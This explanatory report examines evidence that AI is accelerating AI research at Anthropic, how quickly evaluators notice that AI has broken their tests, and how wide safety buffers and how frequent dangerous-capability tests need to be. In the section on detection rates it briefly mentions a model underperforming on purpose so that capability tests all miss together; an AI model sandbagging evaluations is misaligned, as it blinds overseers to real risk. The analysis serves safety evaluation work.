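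The main public evidence is an index that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, like the formula for benchmark scores in the first section. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. If that range is treated as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

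The estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own figure is more reliable. Public data can't show which explanation is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone might reflect a single jump in the spring with no change in pace. The sustained acceleration appears only when the internal models are included.

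METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence because it could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

With that access, METR could also check the August report. It calculated that the private figures behind "less than a factor of 2" implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but readers were unlikely to guess that the figure was within 2% of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic was already over the threshold on that date. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations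 leaned towards thinking it was not. If Anthropic was over the threshold, it took nearly four months to acknowledge it.

### What staff estimates imply

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks that the threshold had already been crossed when METR published. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she also explains why researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of 2. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the methods. If methods account for a share $s$ of normal progress, then doubling the total requires them to improve

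$$f = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

times as fast. That is 3 times if $s$ is a half, and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, the work has to speed up by $f^2$. Cotra allows for some uncertainty in $f$ and arrives at a factor of 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner.

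The same arithmetic also works in reverse, so it can turn what Anthropic's staff have said about their own productivity into an overall pace of progress:

| Staff estimate | Speed-up of their work | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Survey for Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| Survey for Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| Informal reports, autumn 2026 | 12 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

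These figures leave out the effect of ideas running out, which would lower all of them. They also assume that the staff's own estimates are accurate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic did not publish the April survey question or say how long people spent on it. Someone who says AI makes them four times as productive may mean that it writes four times as much code, or that they now do small jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and neither would make research four times as fast.

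Still, the autumn reports are roughly consistent with METR's benchmark estimate, which is based on different evidence. The February survey was also compatible with a substantial acceleration, but Anthropic had mainly used it to judge whether the model could replace a researcher.

### Ratings that rest on judgment

When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic predicted that models would soon solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can, and that evaluations would then have to rely more on expert judgment. It noted that judgment already plays a large part in biology evaluations, where specialists look for dangerous abilities by hand.

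Another advantage of judgment, as the November decision shows, is that a developer can act on a forecast. Benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for a clear doubling in its scores would be making decisions about research it had already done. The wait might also be long, because the estimate is 1.9 with a range from 1.5 to 2.8.

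The main weakness is that outsiders can't check unpublished forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic had also kept material, including forecasts for future models, out of METR's public assessment. Experts also misjudge the pace of progress, as the virology survey showed. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

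Judgment also gives a company more room to reach the answer it prefers. Mowshowitz made a version of this criticism in February in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he reacted to the staff survey with "Yikes" and wrote that the system for ruling out danger had broken down. But he thought that Anthropic's rating was correct and that every other developer's system was worse. In August he was grateful for the new risk report because Anthropic had disclosed problems it could have kept to itself.

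On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold, so it is harder to accuse the company of choosing the convenient answer in this case. But a company may find it easier to admit reaching a threshold when it can accept the consequences, and this declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop developing stronger models. Its policy calls for records of critical development work, AI systems that watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models, more security research and regular tests of alignment. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own the stricter recommendations for the industry as a whole.

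Outsiders could check judgments like these more easily if companies published more about how they reached them. Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic either describe its surveys in enough detail for readers to interpret them or say plainly that it doesn't take the surveys seriously. Redwood would also like senior staff, such as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, to give their own estimates of a precisely defined speed-up, even if they can't reveal all the evidence. Readers could then check later whose estimates were good.

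## What predicts how fast evaluators notice

Evaluators noticed broken tests at very different speeds. Anthropic knew its take-home test no longer worked before candidates could use the model that broke it. ACCA, the accountancy body, kept selling remote exams for more than two and a half years after GPT-4's release. The table lists the cases with the best-documented dates, and a blank cell means no date is documented.

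| Test | Breaking model released | Break acknowledged | Rule changed | Replacement in use | Notice lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | by July 2019 | by July 2019 | | May 2019 | weeks at most | none |
| Homework, New York City schools | 30 Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | Jan 2023 | | about 1 month | near zero |
| Google's remote coding interviews | 30 Nov 2022 | 5 June 2025 | | | 30 months | |
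| Coursework, University of Sydney | 30 Nov 2022 | | 2025 | | | |
| ACCA's remote exams | 14 Mar 2023 | 4 Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 to Mar 2026 | | 32 months | up to 4 months |
| Anthropic's biology rule-out tests | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | | zero | zero |
| Anthropic's take-home test, version 1 | May 2025 | before release | | mid-2025 | negative | weeks |
| Anthropic's take-home test, version 2 | Nov 2025 | before release | | by Jan 2026 | negative | about 2 months |
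| SWE-bench Verified | about Aug 2025 | 23 Feb 2026 | | 23 Feb 2026 (recommended) | 6 months or more | near zero |
| Remote LSAT | | 11 Feb 2026 | Aug 2026 | | | 6 months |
| Anthropic's AI-research rule-out tests | 5 Feb 2026 | 5 Feb 2026 | | 5 Feb 2026 (staff survey) | zero | zero |
| METR's January 2026 tasks | 7 Apr 2026 | 8 May 2026 | | 20 Nov 2026 | 1 month | 6 months |
| STOC 2027, a theory conference | | before 2 Nov 2026 | 2 Nov 2026 | | | |

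Some of the lags depend on a choice of starting date. Google's lag starts with the release of ChatGPT and ACCA's with GPT-4, although neither organisation has named a model. If both started with o1-preview, in September 2024, Google's lag would still be about nine months and ACCA's about 14.

The table's thirteen cases are too few to estimate anything, and each was included because its test broke. Tests that broke without anyone noticing are missing, and they would have the longest lags. Only ten rows have a notice lag. It is about a month or less in seven of them, and four of those come from one company, Anthropic.

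With only ten cases, a meaningless predictor can easily look good. One that picks seven cases at random has about an 18% chance of including at least six of the seven that evaluators noticed fast. With six such predictors, if they are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is about 70%. The six predictors below are therefore hypotheses, and the cases that don't fit them are at least as informative as the ones that do.

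### A conference changes its rules

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do efficiently. Its committee selects papers, and university departments also use its decisions to judge job candidates. This relied on the assumption that people who prove a hard theorem understand it.

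By autumn 2026 this was no longer safe to assume. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools had made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee worried about talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. It also worried about the number of submissions, which had risen in a year by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and now expected 1,200 to 1,600.

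After long debates, the committee's 99 members voted for several changes, which they call experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names, and anyone can read them.
- At least one author must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how.

Papers were due on 2 November. STOC's public list shows 1,665, about twice the usual number and more than the committee's highest estimate.

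The limit of five papers per person probably did little to hold down the number of submissions. It stops one person from submitting 30 papers, but if 800 people who would each have written one paper write two, the total doubles and nobody comes near the limit. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allowed 20 papers per author, or one for people who had never published at a major conference in the field, and its submissions still tripled to 60,000. Both totals might have been higher without the limits.

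The video is a more direct attempt to find out whether authors understand their work. It resembles the oral checks that some universities use, except that nobody asks questions. Authors can prepare it with AI's help, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require only one of them to appear. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, but they don't have to watch the video. Watching every video once would take between 555 and 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each committee member.

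An author could learn a script without understanding the proof. But someone who can explain a proof to experts for 25 minutes has probably learned much of it along the way. That may be enough for a committee that mainly wants speakers who know their own papers.

Hiring committees have the same problem. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reproduces a statement by a group of theory faculty who want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example through a blackboard talk. The cut-off in effect dates the break to July 2026, since a long list of papers counts as evidence only if the papers date from before then.

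Fortnow sees problems with other sources of evidence. Once committees judge people by their AI disclosures, people will write them carefully, perhaps misleadingly. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-written too.

The limit of three was easier to propose because some institutions already had one. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts writes that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers, and that the German and Dutch research funders judge applicants on a few chosen publications. However, only one or two of the jobs she applied for worked this way.

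STOC's explanation does not name a model that broke its test, so its lags are blank in the table, but an account from a neighbouring field gives a rough idea of the timing. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) recalls a conference in early June 2026 where the general opinion was that AI could not yet solve interesting problems in queueing theory. Harlev mostly agreed until GPT-5.6 Sol proved a well-known conjecture in the field on its first attempt and Claude Fable 5 solved several smaller problems. If these models also broke STOC's test, STOC introduced new rules less than five months after the break.

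### Early access, publicity and a second measure

Evaluators noticed soonest when they ran a new model on their own test before the model's release. Anthropic did this with both versions of its take-home test and with its biology and research tests. The researchers who gave GPT-4 the bar exam before its release posted their results within a day of the release. But in most of these cases the evaluator had also built the model, so other differences between AI developers and outside evaluators could also explain the speed.

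Early access to new models does not always help evaluators notice problems sooner. OpenAI could run its own unreleased models on SWE-bench Verified, yet it took half a year or more to drop the benchmark. The scores rose just as they would have on a sound test, and only an audit of the tasks showed what was wrong. New York's schools, by contrast, reacted to ChatGPT in about a month without any early access.

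Evaluators without early access can still try a model on the day it comes out, but they have to test the relevant ability. For its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an optional review of their papers before the deadline by an AI tool built on Google's Gemini. A year before the rules changed, its organisers therefore had experience with models that check proofs, but they did not learn from it whether a model could write a paper good enough to accept.

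*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test closer to that question. The researchers had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. A conference that ran a similar test before each deadline would learn whether its reviewers could still rely on the old signs of quality.

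Publicity is another plausible predictor. Developers advertise high benchmark scores, while students and job candidates who secretly use a model have reason to hide it. This fits the extremes of the table fairly well. GLUE's creators and METR took about a month or less to notice, while Google and ACCA took two and a half years or more. SWE-bench Verified doesn't fit, because developers published their scores on it throughout. Published scores make saturation visible, but people can mistake the effects of contamination for progress.

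New York's schools don't fit either. Students hid their use of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was in the news and any teacher could try it. STOC falls in between. A committee can't easily see how much of a paper a model wrote, but it can count papers, and the rise in papers at SODA and ITCS gave STOC a warning before its own deadline.

Evaluators should also notice faster when they have a second measure that models can't affect. Serrano, the Brown professor, could void his take-home midterm because he had a supervised final to compare it with. Employers have no such measure for the candidates they turn down, which may help explain why Google took so long.

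A second measure probably does little to help evaluators notice a problem early unless somebody has planned the comparison. Most ACCA students already took their exams in test centres, so ACCA could have compared them with remote candidates at any time. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap that widened after 2022 would have been hard to dismiss. Serrano, by contrast, had announced his comparison before the final. A second measure isn't always necessary, since Anthropic noticed the problem with its take-home test by giving the test to a model.

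### Costs, calendars and headroom

People may be slower to admit that a test is broken when admitting it would hurt them. Anthropic's performance team had little to lose by admitting that its hiring test was broken, and would have hired the wrong people if it had kept using it. For ACCA, the same admission meant taking away a convenient exam format and inviting questions about everyone who had recently passed from home. But METR put a warning on its best-known chart within about a month, and Anthropic used the same document to announce the model's results and to acknowledge that its research tests had stopped working.

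In academic research, delay often does little harm to the people who set the rules. Canonne (2026) addresses senior researchers for this reason in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*. Canonne, a member of the STOC committee, quotes a colleague's remark that it is a privilege to contemplate the end of one's profession from a tenured job. Junior researchers still have to find work under the old rules.

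Those rules reward whoever publishes a solution first. Harlev spent three weeks with an advisor turning an AI-generated proof into a clear one, and partway through began to worry that somebody else would publish first. Harlev compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off. If some researchers publish quickly and carelessly, others have to do the same to compete for jobs, and only a change in the incentives can stop it.

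Harlev therefore urges small journals and conferences not to wait for a consensus, since they can change their rules quickly. Huiberts suggests that going first may even be an advantage, because good researchers prefer departments that don't count papers. Staff in those departments still have to do more work. Mathematicians who met in October concede in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) that many of the changes they want may temporarily place greater burdens on faculty.

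How often an evaluator can change the rules affects the response lag more than the notice lag. If rules can change only once a year and a break comes at a random time, the evaluator waits six months on average to respond, even if it notices at once. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has a yearly schedule like this. For 2026 it banned text written by language models. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use such text if they disclose it.

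FOCS, the other leading theory conference, makes a good comparison with STOC because both serve the same researchers, who saw the same AI results. STOC had new rules in force on 2 November 2026. FOCS discussed possible changes a week later, at its 2026 meeting, and *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio) is collecting opinions until 4 January 2027. The FOCS organisers don't seem to have been slower to notice. They had just held their 2026 conference, so they had more time before the next one.

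Evaluators who can change a test at any time may still respond slowly. METR, for example, took more than six months to replace its tasks because suitable new ones were hard to build.

The last possible predictor is headroom, or how far scores on a test can still rise. When little headroom is left, evaluators can see that the test will soon stop being useful, and some of them act early. GLUE's creators were building SuperGLUE while GLUE still had a little headroom, and METR warned in January 2026 that the latest models failed few of its tasks. A lot of headroom can give evaluators false confidence, but it didn't delay the news of o3's jump on FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced the result itself.

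Evaluators can also misjudge how much headroom they have, as the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed. For an exam taken by people, the relevant gap is between the best model's score and the pass mark. An examining body that never gives its exam to a model won't know when that gap has closed. Headroom may therefore be a better predictor of who has a replacement ready than of who notices first.

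### Does it help to be close to the technology?

Early access is one way of being close to the technology, and forecasts give more evidence on whether closeness helps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

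| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | most forecasters | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
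| AI solves an open problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems | median AI researcher, December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's.

This ranking suggests that closeness helps, but company leaders also have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress. When progress is rapid, optimism and good information can lead to the same forecasts, so eighteen months of one trend can't separate the two explanations. Working in the field was not enough by itself. The last row of the table comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and their median answer was 28 years too late.

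Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like one from 10% to 12%. The S-shaped curve used earlier to relate scores to capability supports this. With $\alpha_b = 1$, rising from 2% to 4% takes 0.71 units of capability, from 10% to 20% takes 0.81, and from 10% to 12% takes only 0.20. An evaluator who sees a model reach 4% on a hard test may therefore have much less time left than the score suggests.

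Forecasters sometimes do fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in a survey with scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on the benchmark most relevant to danger, the set of hacking exercises called Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, so they provide little evidence about surprises over longer periods.

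Ajeya Cotra's experience shows that a forecast can quickly go out of date, even when the forecaster is very close to the measurements. On 14 January 2026 she predicted METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. She allowed for a faster recent trend and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40.

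In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative" and she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She did not trust the 12-hour figure, because its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once.

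The correction may have been too large. In November METR measured up to 27 hours on its new tasks, close to Cotra's January median and far below 100 hours. The comparison is imperfect because she had been guessing about tasks like the old ones, and the new ones are different. Being close to the technology didn't give her a reliable estimate in either month, but it did let her see in February that METR's tasks were nearly saturated. She warned that her colleagues might struggle to build new ones that could keep up.

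### Is slow response the real problem?

Another way to read the table is that people notice a break quickly but institutions are slow to respond. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for a similar delay, between a change in technology and the changes in law and custom it requires. One of his examples was workers' compensation, which American states enacted decades after factory machinery had made injuries common. David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change its course but can't foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it is difficult to change.

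Kapoor and colleagues take a similar view of AI. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them had set out the idea in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument is about society as a whole, of which tests are a small part, but it implies that response lags should usually be longer than notice lags.

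In several cases, people noticed a problem quickly but solved it slowly or not at all. If METR's notice dates from Cotra's post in February rather than the official warning in May, METR noticed before the model that broke its tasks was public, then took about nine months to replace them. New York reacted to ChatGPT in a month but still has no way to make homework trustworthy. In large technology companies, many interviewers suspected cheating and changed their own questions, while their employers kept the old format. Harlev says that opinion about AI in mathematics changed within half a year, while most incentives stayed the same. Canonne calls academia a "historically very slow-moving object".

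The ACCA and SWE-bench Verified cases suggest the opposite, since both evaluators took at least half a year to acknowledge the break, then acted within four months. Evaluators can also miss a break in the answers they are assessing, as the markers at Reading and the interviewers in interviewing.io's experiment did.

Public dates may not settle this. An organisation that notices a problem privately has a reason to say nothing until it has a solution, because an exam that its own examiners call unreliable is hard to keep selling. OpenAI recommended a replacement on the day it dropped SWE-bench Verified, and ACCA announced its doubts together with its new rules. If either had known for months, part of its notice lag in the table is actually response lag. Internal emails and minutes would show when each organisation noticed, but outsiders rarely see them.

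A quick response can also be a poor one. New York's schools chancellor turned against the block on ChatGPT within months, and FAccT's ban on AI-written text lasted one edition. Kapoor and colleagues think established institutions provide stability as well as cause delay, and want to reform them rather than preserve them unchanged or wait for AI to displace them. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, similarly objects that asking what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators, when they could decide what they want to happen.

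Evaluators can shorten the response lag by starting on a replacement before the old test fails. GLUE's creators did this and had SuperGLUE ready in time. Building a replacement was easier for them than for METR because they could assemble SuperGLUE from about 30 proposals for short language tasks, while METR had to find work that takes a skilled person several days.

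## How often to test for dangerous capabilities

If a developer takes six months to notice that its model can help people make biological weapons, it may have been selling access to the model that whole time without strong enough safeguards. Tests take time to run and safeguards take time to build, so a developer that does nothing until a model reaches a capability threshold will have its safeguards ready too late, even if its tests work perfectly.

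The usual remedy is to set an alert that comes before the dangerous level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold below each of the company's main capability thresholds. The alert should trigger if a model might reach the capability threshold before the company's next full assessment. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. If it is wide enough, the next test will detect that a model has passed the alert threshold in time for the company to have safeguards ready before any model becomes dangerous.

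### Two ways a buffer can fail

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways periodic testing can fail. In the first, the developer tests too rarely. The gap between the warning signs and the danger is smaller than expected, and a model that was safe at one test becomes dangerous before the next. In the second, there is no warning period. The developer expects models to learn some easier skill first, but the dangerous skill arrives at the same time, perhaps because one improvement produced both.

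Testing more often helps with the first failure but does little about the second, because the sign the developer is watching for comes too late.

A model can also become more capable between tests without any new training. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show that a model has a capability but can't rule one out, and that developers should not rely on them as their main protection. Developers' frameworks still depend heavily on such tests, so the likely delay in testing matters.

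### How late a test is likely to be

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) puts danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in its examples, with the capability threshold at 5. Each test targets one level of danger. A model always fails tests above its true level, and each test below that level has some chance of revealing what the model can do. The sensitivity $k$ measures how good the tests are per unit of the scale.

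Over a short stretch of the scale of length $h$, the tests catch the model with a probability of about $kh$ and miss it with a probability of $1-kh$. A model that is a distance $d$ beyond the threshold has gone through $d/h$ such stretches. The chance that the tests in all of them missed it is

$$(1-kh)^{d/h} \rightarrow e^{-kd}$$

as the stretches get shorter. For a strong and a weak set of tests, this gives:

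| Distance beyond the threshold | Chance of a miss, $k = 2$ | Chance of a miss, $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 78% |
| 1 | 14% | 61% |
| 2 | 2% | 37% |
| 5 (top of the scale) | under 0.01% | 8% |

On average, a model gets 0.5 units past the threshold before the strong tests detect it. The average for the weak tests is about 1.5 units, counting only the crossings they detect. If one unit took 3.6 months, the doubling time in METR's latest estimate, these lags would be about two months for the strong tests and five and a half months for the weak ones.

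Now suppose that the developer has few tests for the most dangerous abilities, so that sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The weak suite then covers one unit at 0.5 and four units at 0.1, and its chance of missing the crossing altogether is

$$e^{-(0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4)} = e^{-0.9} \approx 0.41$$

The strong suite misses only 9% of crossings, because it catches most models within the first unit. But if the threshold were at 8, where both suites have few tests, each would miss 82%.

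In this model, tests above the threshold are useful even though the developer has to act at the threshold, because an AI system can cross it and still fail the tests there. Harder tests give the developer more chances to find out. A suite with only hard tests also does badly, because the developer learns nothing as systems become more dangerous and may have no safeguards ready when a system finally passes a test. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current level of danger and tests well above it.

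The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $k$ for a real set of tests. The model also makes some strong assumptions:

- There is only one scale of danger. A real model may be excellent at hacking and poor at laboratory biology, so each area needs its own scale.
- There are no false alarms. If a model passes a test for level 6, it really is at level 6 or above.
- Tests at different levels miss independently. If a model underperforms on purpose, or lacks the same tool in every test, they may all miss together.

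The second assumption fits current practice worst, because a high score on a rule-out test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Harder tests would also help with this problem, but only if they resemble the real danger more closely.

### How wide a buffer needs to be

Bova and colleagues measure lag in units of danger. To set an alert threshold, a developer also has to know how fast models move along the scale. Let $t$ be the time between tests, $r$ the time it takes to report a result, $s$ the time it takes to add safeguards and $D$ the time in which capability doubles. In the worst case, a model passes the alert threshold just after a test, and the developer needs the whole of $t + r + s$ to respond. Capability grows in that time by a factor of

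$$B = 2^{(t+r+s)/D}$$

so the alert threshold has to be at least $B$ times below the danger level.

Suppose that a developer tests every six months, takes one month to report and needs three months to add safeguards, for a total of ten months. When METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, they were doubling about every seven months, which gives a buffer of a factor of 2.7. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the buffer is a factor of 6.9.

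| Time between tests | Total delay | Buffer, 7-month doubling | Buffer, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| continuous testing | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 month | 5 months | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 3 months | 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 6 months | 10 months | 2.7 times | 6.9 times |
| 12 months | 16 months | 4.9 times | 22 times |

Even continuous testing requires a buffer of 2.2, because the safeguards still take three months to build. A developer that had its safeguards ready in advance could keep testing every six months with a buffer of only 3.8, the same buffer it would need if it tested every three months and built the safeguards afterwards.

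Suppose a developer decides that a model with a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would be dangerous. The alert threshold would be about 60 hours with the slower doubling and 23 hours with the faster one. Public models have already reached 27 hours.

A buffer can also become too narrow if it isn't updated. A developer that chose a buffer of 2.7 in early 2025 and never changed it would now have about five months between the alert and the danger level. Its tests are six months apart, so a model could go from below the alert to past the danger level between tests.

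All this assumes steady growth. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at about 12 hours. Steady growth at the faster rate would have reached 8.3 hours, so the new model's time horizon was about 1.4 times what the trend predicted. The buffer would have to grow from 6.9 to about 10 to absorb one jump like this. The real jump may have been much larger or smaller, since METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain.

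Testing more often doesn't reduce the part of the buffer needed for sudden jumps. A developer that tests every month needs a buffer of 2.6 for steady growth, but a single fourfold jump could still take a model from just below the alert threshold to well past the danger level, with no model in between to test.

The time-horizon scale may mislead because it comes largely from software tasks, and a model that can work on software for twice as long is not necessarily twice as close to helping with a biological weapon. Bova and colleagues warn that danger may follow an S-shaped curve as general capability rises, barely changing for a long time and then increasing steeply. In that case, a buffer that looks large in hours could leave very little room before a model becomes dangerous.

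Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian found a range where difficulty barely rises with length, and there a sevenfold buffer, from 3 minutes to 21, would have been almost useless. If the human times behind the horizons could also be off by a factor of 2.3, as one reanalysis of METR's data suggests, a cautious developer would multiply the buffer by that too, raising it from seven to about 16.

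*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes buffers that adjust to the pace of progress. The idea comes from banking, where regulators can make banks hold more capital when lending is growing unusually fast. Safeguards would tighten when capability is rising quickly across the industry and relax when progress slows. Because the rate is measured over weeks to a few quarters, it would lag behind a sudden jump, so a bad result on a dangerous-capability test could also tighten the safeguards at once. Such rules would have corrected the outdated buffer of 2.7 automatically. But the proposal needs a public body to collect data from competing companies, and some of its weights are uncalibrated placeholders.

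### What companies have promised

The early frameworks also adjusted to the pace of progress, but more simply, by tying testing to effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods. OpenAI (2023) planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a new assessment after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

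Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a ninefold rise in a year as an example of normal progress, and 81-fold as double that pace. With these figures, the old compute rules would have triggered a test this often:

| Rule | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: twofold rise | every 3.8 months | every 1.9 months |
| Anthropic, 2025: fourfold rise | every 7.6 months | every 3.8 months |
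| Google DeepMind, 2024: sixfold rise | every 9.8 months | every 4.9 months |

When progress doubles in speed, these rules automatically halve the interval between tests. All three companies have since replaced them with looser ones.

By February 2025 Google DeepMind intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Its April 2026 framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. Later versions need another only if they are meaningfully more capable in a way that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Google checks for such changes after each round of post-training, using general benchmarks among other evidence. It says it may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if progress makes the buffer inadequate, but it sets no fixed interval and doesn't say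 how wide the buffer should be.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) objects to waiting until a developer notices a jump in capability before testing again. Waiting is a serious weakness because the tests are largely meant to detect such jumps. General benchmarks may miss a jump because they are saturated or don't cover the ability that has changed.

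Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low grades. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. But they graded only what companies had written, and a company may test more often than it promises. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions they graded.

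Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing the situation on a date no more than 30 days earlier. When reports are six months apart, the public's information can be about seven months old by the time the next one appears, the same as the testing and reporting delay in the example above. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly.

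Those 30 days start when the company makes the determination, which could be long after staff began using the model. The policy has no separate alert threshold for automated research, though it says adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible". The condition that Anthropic should "observe or expect" faster progress partly serves the same purpose.

The new policy also dropped Anthropic's more basic commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in the company's new public roadmap are explicitly not hard commitments. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees insisting that the old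 policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

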